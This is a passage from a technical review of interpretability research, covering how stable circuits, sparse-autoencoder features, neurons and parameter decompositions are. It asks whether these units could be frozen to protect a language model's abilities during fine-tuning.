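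In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven such choices together, using only options that appear in published code. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. The overlap is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with a 10,000-edge one.

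But circuits of equal size also disagreed. Mahale classified each circuit by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and 27% of equal-sized pairs fell into different classes, compared with 38% for random circuits. Circuit discovery therefore finds something real about the model, but a developer who froze layers based on one analysis could easily have frozen others based on a different, equally defensible one.

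### A less noisy score

Better scoring can remove some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. Suppose the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. Let $a^k$ be one number in an edge's activation at step $k$, and $g^k$ the gradient of the metric with respect to it. The two scores are then

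$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

EAP-IG gives the gradient from each step the same weight, while conductance-based EAP (CEAP) weights it by how far the activation moves during that step.

This difference can reverse the ranking of two edges. Suppose the first edge's activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The edge truly contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and CEAP gives it that score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets about 1.11. The second edge moves by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, even though the first contributes less.

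Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's but were not consistently more faithful. CEAP therefore improves repeatability, but the experiment analysed each sentence template separately, and differences between templates turned out to be the harder problem.

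### Different sentences, different circuits

Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts written from different templates (sentence patterns with slots for particular words). The prompts fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They found that circuits depended on templates in Pythia-160M too.

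In one pair of prompts, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. They shared about 164 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07. The first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22.

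The first prompt's circuit did not work on the second prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that it pushed the model in the wrong direction, but a circuit that carried no useful information could also give a negative score, because the activations outside the circuit came from a corrupted prompt that calls for the other verb form. The score on the corrupted prompt would settle which explanation is right, but their comparison doesn't include it.

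This seems to conflict with the 0.80 overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that rewording made little difference. In one case, with a 7-billion-weight model, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction had 74.9% edge overlap, compared with 65–70% for circuits from two halves of the same dataset.

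This is probably because those paraphrases changed the wording, while the agreement templates changed the grammar. The next verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence about senators, but with the last noun in the one about teachers and a parent. Both are subject-verb agreement, but finding the subject takes different steps. So what a person considers one task may be several tasks for a model, and someone choosing prompts can't tell in advance which ones belong to the same task for the model.

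The same is true of larger models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They tested whether a circuit from one variant stayed faithful on another, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

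The failures to transfer could be large. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read a list of objects in boxes and had to name the contents of one box. The circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Edge overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

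Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with high faithfulness isn't necessarily a single mechanism. They mixed arithmetic problems with the questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The result had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, whereas the circuit found on each task alone failed on the other. The search had in effect merged two circuits, since about 28% of the edges it found were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic one and 55% were only in the one for boxes.

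Wu and colleagues tested whether a model with fewer connections would have to reuse one circuit for every template. They used publicly released coding models, some trained to keep most of their weights at zero. When the task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model that predicted text about as well. On a task about "else" and "elif" in Python, the average overlap was 0.39 in both models. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may have been using the same few weights for everything.

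### Is there a stable core?

These comparisons all count edges equally, so two circuits could share every important edge and differ only in those near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues raise this possibility, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for it in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion weights) sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the model should continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits.

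The circuits differed in their edges but worked on each other's data. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave a similar result. The method was able to detect differences, since it found them in small networks trained to use different components for two rules.

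This is good evidence that some of the instability is harmless. But it concerns different words in the same kind of sequence, while Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure. The two results are compatible if a model has a stable core for each structure.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found something between the two in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, scored every edge for each type and grouped types whose edges ranked similarly. With a rank correlation cutoff of 0.6, there were about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were grouped separately from those with it second, and in some cases swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. With a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 types formed a single group. Sun takes this to mean that addition depends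 on a common set of components. That may be right, but a group can also form because each type resembles the next, even if the first and last have little in common.

Sun's approach keeps a score for every edge instead of selecting a subset, which removes the instability at the cut-off. Averaging can help for the same reason. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from features (directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts) and combines them into vectors that change the model's behaviour. Across two samples of examples, edge overlap was 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for toxic text, but the vectors were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. A method that protects directions might therefore be less affected by an unstable circuit than one that relies on a list of components.

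A list of components is also more repeatable than a list of edges, and components are what a developer can freeze. In the same experiment, the circuits' nodes overlapped by 0.62 and 0.86, slightly more than their edges. But components are less specific to a task. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for unrelated tasks often had an edge overlap of only 0.05 to 0.15, but a node overlap of at least about 0.25.

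Méloux and colleagues' data suggest a core of common edges for the greater-than task, in which a model continues a date with a later year. Across 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small with many settings varied at once, one edge appeared in 92% of circuits and 44 edges appeared in at least half. But seven of the ten most common edges start or end at an MLP layer, and these seven edges involve seven of the model's twelve MLP layers. Freezing those MLP layers to protect this one ability would fix 33 million weights, about 39% of the weights in all the model's layers.

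### When several circuits fit equally well

More data and better scores would reduce noise, but they wouldn't identify a single circuit if a model contains several that each explain its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit could be read as more than 500 arrangements of logic gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

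Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Networks had fewer valid explanations when trained on more logic functions at once, up to about four, so a language model that has to fit thousands of abilities into its weights might have fewer alternative circuits for each. Nobody can list all of a language model's circuits to check. We would expect the variation between samples in GPT-2 and Llama if many circuits fit, but as the 2026 paper notes, noise alone could also produce it.

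Several good explanations may be as useful as one for predicting or changing a model's behaviour, but they can cause problems when choosing which weights to protect. If a model has two circuits for a skill, both normally contribute to its output. Freezing one preserves its weights, but fine-tuning can still change the other and what it adds to the residual stream. The frozen circuit may or may not compensate, and its faithfulness score before training isn't enough to predict whether it will.

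Because the circuit found depends on the template, freezing it may not protect the same behavior in other sentences. Suppose a developer finds the agreement circuit using sentences like the one about senators, freezes its components and fine-tunes the model on legal documents. A test on similar sentences could show that agreement has survived even though the model has become worse at sentences like "The teachers the parent", which it handles through mostly different edges. The damage might be limited, because circuits with few edges in common can still share heads and MLP layers. None of these experiments fine-tuned a model with a circuit frozen, so they don't measure the damage.

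Searching for the circuit on many templates at once should help, since Rai and colleagues' mixed dataset produced a circuit that worked for both of its tasks. But each new template may add components to the frozen set, leaving less of the model free to learn, and users will always write sentences that the developer didn't include. A fair test of a frozen circuit would therefore measure retention on templates that weren't used to find it.

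## Can features and neurons be traced to particular weights?

Features and neurons are smaller units than the attention heads and whole MLP layers that usually make up a circuit. A neuron has its own weights, which a developer could freeze, but a feature is a direction in the model's activations. The methods that find features train a second network, so a developer who wants to protect a feature still has to work out which of the model's weights produce it.

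### How researchers find features

Researchers turned to features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

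A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $x$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. ReLU SAEs do this by penalising the sum of the entries, and TopK SAEs by keeping only the $k$ largest. Each entry of $f$ is one feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction it reads from, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes to.

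A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for what the layer computes. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained transcoders for GPT-2's attention layers as well, with about 10 to 20 features active on each token for queries and keys.

### From features back to weights

Suppose a feature reads the residual stream along the direction $e$, and an earlier MLP layer has added $Wh$ to the stream, where $h$ holds the activations of its neurons. That layer contributes

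$$e^\top W h = \sum_{i,j} e_i\, W_{ij}\, h_j$$

to the feature's input. A weight $W_{ij}$ takes part whenever $e_i$ and $h_j$ are both nonzero. Feature directions rarely contain many zeros, so the feature depends on nearly all the output weights of every active neuron. The same weight also appears in the sum for every other feature with a nonzero $e_i$. Freezing the weights behind one feature would therefore mean freezing most of the matrix.

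Researchers can instead describe the connection between two features directly. If one feature writes along $d$ and a later one reads along $e$, raising the first by 1 raises the input to the second by $e \cdot d$. The model doesn't store this number, called a virtual weight, but researchers can compute it from the two directions, multiplying by any real weight matrices between them.

Virtual weights can be large even when the connection has no use. For example, suppose a model whose residual stream has only two dimensions must map each of three input tokens to its own matching output. The best it can do is give each input-output pair its own direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. Each token then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the other two. No choice of vectors can keep the three wanted weights at 1 and make the six unwanted ones zero, because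 that table of weights would have rank 3, and a table that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2. Researchers call the unwanted weights interference weights.

### Interference in a trained model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer they trained on English text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They left out the normalisation steps that most transformers have, so multiplying the model's matrices gives the virtual weights exactly. They also replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term.

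The simplest virtual weights connect an input token directly to an output token. There are 4,096 × 4,096 of these, or almost 17 million. Each is a sum of 256 products, so it depends on 512 real weights. Each real weight in a token's input vector helps set 4,096 virtual weights on this path alone. The model's 2.9 million real weights produce about 331 million virtual weights in total, including those on paths through attention and through the transcoder's features.

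In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight has almost no effect on the prediction because other paths outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores to separate cases like this from useful connections. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. For a weight $w$ that runs from a unit with activation $s$ to an output token with probability $p$, it is

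$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p(1-p)\right].$$

Suppose two weights start from a token that makes up 0.1% of the tokens in text. The first has size 2 and points to an output with a probability of 0.0001, so its effectiveness is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. The second has size 1 and points to an output with a probability of 0.3, so its effectiveness is about $10^{-4}$. The smaller weight is about 500 times as effective because it affects a token the model is much more likely to predict.

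Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For weights that point to an output token, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 when that token comes next and 0 otherwise. The first term is negative if $w$ is positive, because removing the weight makes a competing token less likely. The second term is what the weight adds to the correct answer. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", only the first term remains, and the weight can only do harm.

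Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Size was misleading for some units but a good guide for others, such as a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights connected it to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative average. But many of the averages were too close to zero to distinguish from noise, the total harm was only about a thirteenth of the total help, and the most effective weights were helpful.

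Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of real weights in the model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 90% of the total helpfulness comes from 2.4% of the virtual weights, which is still about 8 million.

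Single virtual weights can also be misleading because their effects can cancel out. One feature was active on newlines in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs came from a token's position in the text, by two routes, but they almost exactly offset each other. The feature was selective because a set of negative weights suppressed it on other kinds of white space.

### Holding a connection fixed

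A developer can't freeze or delete a virtual weight directly because, as Turner and colleagues note, changing just one doesn't correspond to any edit of the real weights. But a developer can preserve one by restricting how the real weights change. For example, if the output vectors are frozen, the virtual weight from "IN" to "E" stays the same as long as every update to the input vector of "IN" is perpendicular to the output vector of "E". This rules out one of 256 directions for the update.

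Each further connection we preserve rules out another direction in which the input vector can change. Preserving 256 independent connections from "IN" fixes its input vector completely. If the most helpful 2.4% of virtual weights were spread evenly, each token would have about 100 connections to protect on this path, so the method could remove much of the vector's freedom to change. Larger models have more dimensions but also more features to connect.

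Blocking directions is therefore practical only if the developer has just a few features to protect. It also depends on finding the right ones.

### Do two SAEs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. An SAE's features have no natural order, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the read directions and once for the write directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

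By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The nearest feature in the other SAE was active on fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages. A developer who trained only the second SAE would not have found a feature for those citations. On average, though, features that appeared in more SAEs were easier to describe.

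Longer training made the features more repeatable, but adding more features made them less so. ReLU SAEs shared more of their features than TopK ones did, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which smaller ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90%. A developer who needs a repeatable list might therefore prefer a small ReLU SAE, though it would describe the model more coarsely.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction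 is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found a definite set of features. These figures don't measure how well two SAEs would agree if both were trained on 500 million tokens, the comparison a developer would care about most.

Some of the disagreement may be harmless for protection. Ghosh and colleagues describe later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs could then divide up the same plane with different axes. Projection gives the same result for either. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane, any other such set can be written as $UR$, where $R$ is a rotation or reflection, and

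$$(UR)(UR)^\top = U R R^\top U^\top = UU^\top.$$

The projection $I - UU^\top$ blocks the same updates whichever axes the SAE finds for the same subspace, so a developer who protects the whole subspace might not need the individual features to be repeatable. The subspace must be small, however. The Llama SAE uses 131,000 features to describe a vector of only 4,096 numbers, so protecting all of them would block every direction.

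### Neurons as an alternative

Two people who download the same model get the same neurons, so the list of units is repeatable by construction. Each neuron also has definite weights. In most recent models, a neuron computes

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

and adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the layer's input and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ belong to that neuron alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, they come to 12,288 weights.

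A neuron's weights can also give clues to its role without any data. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the directions that neurons read and write in 12 models. The typical neuron in early layers writes in a direction similar to the one it reads, which strengthens that signal in the residual stream, while the typical neuron in the last layers writes in the opposite direction, which weakens the signal.

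If each neuron also had one clear job, neurons would be a natural unit to protect. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that they mostly do. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since they can have different roles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

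On this view, much of what looked like random mixing is a single concept that has broadened to include related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed nearly impossible to interpret. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Superposition caused by a shortage of neurons would not explain this improvement, because the network stayed the same size.

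The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata says, because it changes with how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages. One can reasonably ignore those responses when trying to understand the neuron, but they may matter when trying to protect the model's knowledge of other ships.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B relies on weak activations. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On each token, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using a neuron's description,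 another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospels, the fourth of which is by John. The neuron adds "John" in both cases.

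This neuron is easy to interpret, but it is awkward to protect because its single output meaning has at least two uses. Freezing it to preserve knowledge of the Bible would also restrict what the model can learn about software. So a neuron with a single meaning can still serve more than one ability.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Linsefors reasons that doing both would create too much noise, and also cites a method for splitting up a model's weights that found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If this is right, a neuron can have a clear meaning while its connections to other neurons still overlap, as they do in Turner and colleagues' model, so interference remains a problem.

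### How many neurons does a larger model need?

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured what share of its neurons each model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

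| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The original figure also omits the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. With its neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit.

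Neurons in experts look selective partly because the router sends each expert similar tokens. In two other MoE models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study had not yet run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token's identity.

Cammarata's main claim is about what neurons mean, not how many a model uses, so these results don't refute it. But they do matter for freezing, because each neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model has three vectors of 5,376 numbers. The 286,000 neurons used for one token therefore have about 4.6 billion weights, or about 17% of the model.

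### One token and a whole ability

An ability involves many tokens, and each may need different neurons. Suppose every token needs 8% of the neurons in a layer. If related tokens all need the same 8%, a developer can protect the ability by freezing that small set. If each token needs an independent random 8%, then 30 tokens together will need $1 - 0.92^{30}$, or about 92%, of the layer. Real models presumably fall in between, but removing weak activations separately on each token can't show where, because it gives the same result in both cases.

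A more useful experiment would choose one set of neurons for an entire task, set all the others to zero on every token, and test the model on new examples. As inneratom-ai points out, Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits of neurons can be both sparse and faithful, which is closer to what protection requires. But such a circuit might depend on the prompts used to find it, as circuits of heads and MLP layers often do.

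Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still follow how the model recalled it.

Because the fact is spread across a group of neurons, losing one will usually leave it intact, so a developer doesn't have to identify every neuron correctly. But fine-tuning changes many neurons at once, and small shifts could add up to an error that no single shift would cause. Guarding against that would mean freezing the whole group, including neurons that other facts also use, like the one for "John". The new task may need these neurons too, since Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining.

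## Can the weights themselves be divided into mechanisms?

Importance scores pick out single weights, and circuits pick out heads and layers. A developer who freezes either assumes that an ability occupies some subset of the model's weights. A layer with only two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how this assumption can fail. Suppose its weight matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 1.5\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

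The piece with the factor 1.5 responds to the sum of the inputs. It maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to (0, 0). The piece with the factor 0.5 responds to their difference, leaving (1, −1) unchanged and mapping (1, 1) to (0, 0). These are separate mechanisms, but each uses all four entries of the matrix. A developer who wanted to preserve the sum mechanism by freezing entries would have to freeze the whole matrix, which would prevent the layer from learning anything.

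Restricting the direction of each update avoids this. Let $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and replace every update $\Delta$ with $\Delta(I - vv^\top)$. Since $(I - vv^\top)v = 0$, the layer's output on inputs along $v$ can't change. Suppose training would raise the top-left weight by 0.4. The projected update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

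The layer still turns (1, 1) into (3, 3). It now turns (1, −1) into (1.4, −1), the same result as without the projection.

The method for protecting directions described earlier multiplies an update on the left by a projection, which stops the update from changing the matrix's output along chosen directions. Multiplying on the right instead preserves the matrix's response to chosen input directions. Freezing a column is the special case where $v$ is a single input coordinate. In a matrix with $n$ inputs, protecting $k$ independent input directions removes a fraction $k/n$ of the update's degrees of freedom, the same as freezing $k$ columns. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, so the developer has to project the final update, not just the gradient.

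The guarantee covers only the part of an input that lies along $v$. The input (3, 1) equals 2 × (1, 1) + (1, −1), and the projected update changes its output from (7, 5) to (7.4, 5).

### Which split is the right one?

The same matrix can also be split into its two rows, its two columns, or infinitely many other pairs. Algebra alone gives no reason to prefer the sum-and-difference split, but the layer's inputs can. If the layer only ever receives multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), each input needs one piece of the sum-and-difference split but both pieces of the row split. If it only ever receives multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs one piece of the column split but both pieces of the sum-and-difference split. Parameter decomposition methods search for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible.

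Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). Each APD component is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. The researchers argue that even if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across neurons in several layers, a single such vector implements that knowledge. APD trains the components to add up to the original weights, with each spanning as few layers and directions as possible. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every component matters, runs the network with only the top $k$, and trains those to reproduce the original output.

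APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But every component takes as much memory as the whole network, so splitting a network of 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers. APD also worked only within a narrow range of settings and required guessing $k$ in advance.

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents,

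$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

A subcomponent reads the input along $v_c$ and adds $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ to the output. Each subcomponent of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to specify, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A mechanism that spans several matrices is a group of subcomponents.

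The stochastic method also replaces the gradient estimates with a direct test. For each input, a helper network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. A penalty on the importances trains the helper to mark as many subcomponents as possible as unneeded. The method worked on all the toy networks that APD had handled and on two harder ones, but the paper didn't apply it to a language model.

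### Why VPD uses an adversary

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides the weights into pieces and has four goals for them. The pieces should be parameter-faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix absorbs any difference, and training keeps it small. The pieces should also be minimal, meaning each input needs as few of them as possible. The other two goals, that the pieces be simple and mechanistically faithful, take more explaining.

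Rank-one subcomponents are fairly simple, but one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs. VPD discourages this with a penalty of about $n \log_2(1 + n)$ for a subcomponent that matters on $n$ tokens in a batch. If one subcomponent does two jobs, each on a different set of 1,000 tokens, the penalty is about 21,900. If two subcomponents do one job each, the total penalty is about 19,900, so the penalty pushes training towards splitting the jobs.

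Mechanistic faithfulness means that removing any combination of unneeded subcomponents, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues show why this matters with a decomposition that has one component for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text. Although this decomposition is only a lookup table, it perfectly passes a test that keeps the needed component and removes all the others. It fails a test that leaves some of the others partly in place, because they interfere.

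Random removals catch some of these failures. But with thousands of subcomponents, the effects of random changes tend to offset one another, and a harmful combination may never come up. VPD therefore also searches for harmful combinations. It uses gradient ascent to adjust how much each unneeded subcomponent is shrunk, so as to disturb the output as much as possible, then trains the decomposition to keep that disturbance small.

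This goal is the closest of the four to what protection requires. If an old task doesn't need a subcomponent, a developer would like to let fine-tuning change that subcomponent freely. But VPD only tests shrinking a subcomponent, partly or all the way to zero. Fine-tuning can also enlarge a subcomponent, change what it reads or writes, or add directions that no subcomponent covers.

### VPD on a small language model

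Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 of these did anything, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model on held-out text. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss as the pieces.

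| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, the subcomponents account for nearly all of the model, but the list of those needed for each token is less complete. Removing every subcomponent not on the list leaves the model performing as it did early in training. A developer who protected only the listed subcomponents would leave out many small contributions that together matter.

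The adversary can also do a lot of damage if it searches for long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones, which is 0 when they match. It rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They argue that complete robustness would be too strict a demand, since an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the model that do almost nothing. Random removals probably understate the harm fine-tuning can do, because fine-tuning, though not adversarial, moves many weights in a coordinated way.

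VPD compares well with transcoders, which are sparse networks that stand in for MLP layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers and trained each method in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. Part of that advantage came from the training objective, because VPD is trained on the model's final output and transcoders are usually trained on each layer's output. With matched objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better, though it held up better on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

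VPD also seems less sensitive than transcoders to how many pieces the researcher allows. When the number allowed rose eightfold, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly every feature they had. This suggests that the model has a definite number of pieces for VPD to find. It doesn't show that runs with different random seeds find the same pieces, since they could find the same number with different directions.

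### Mechanisms that cross heads

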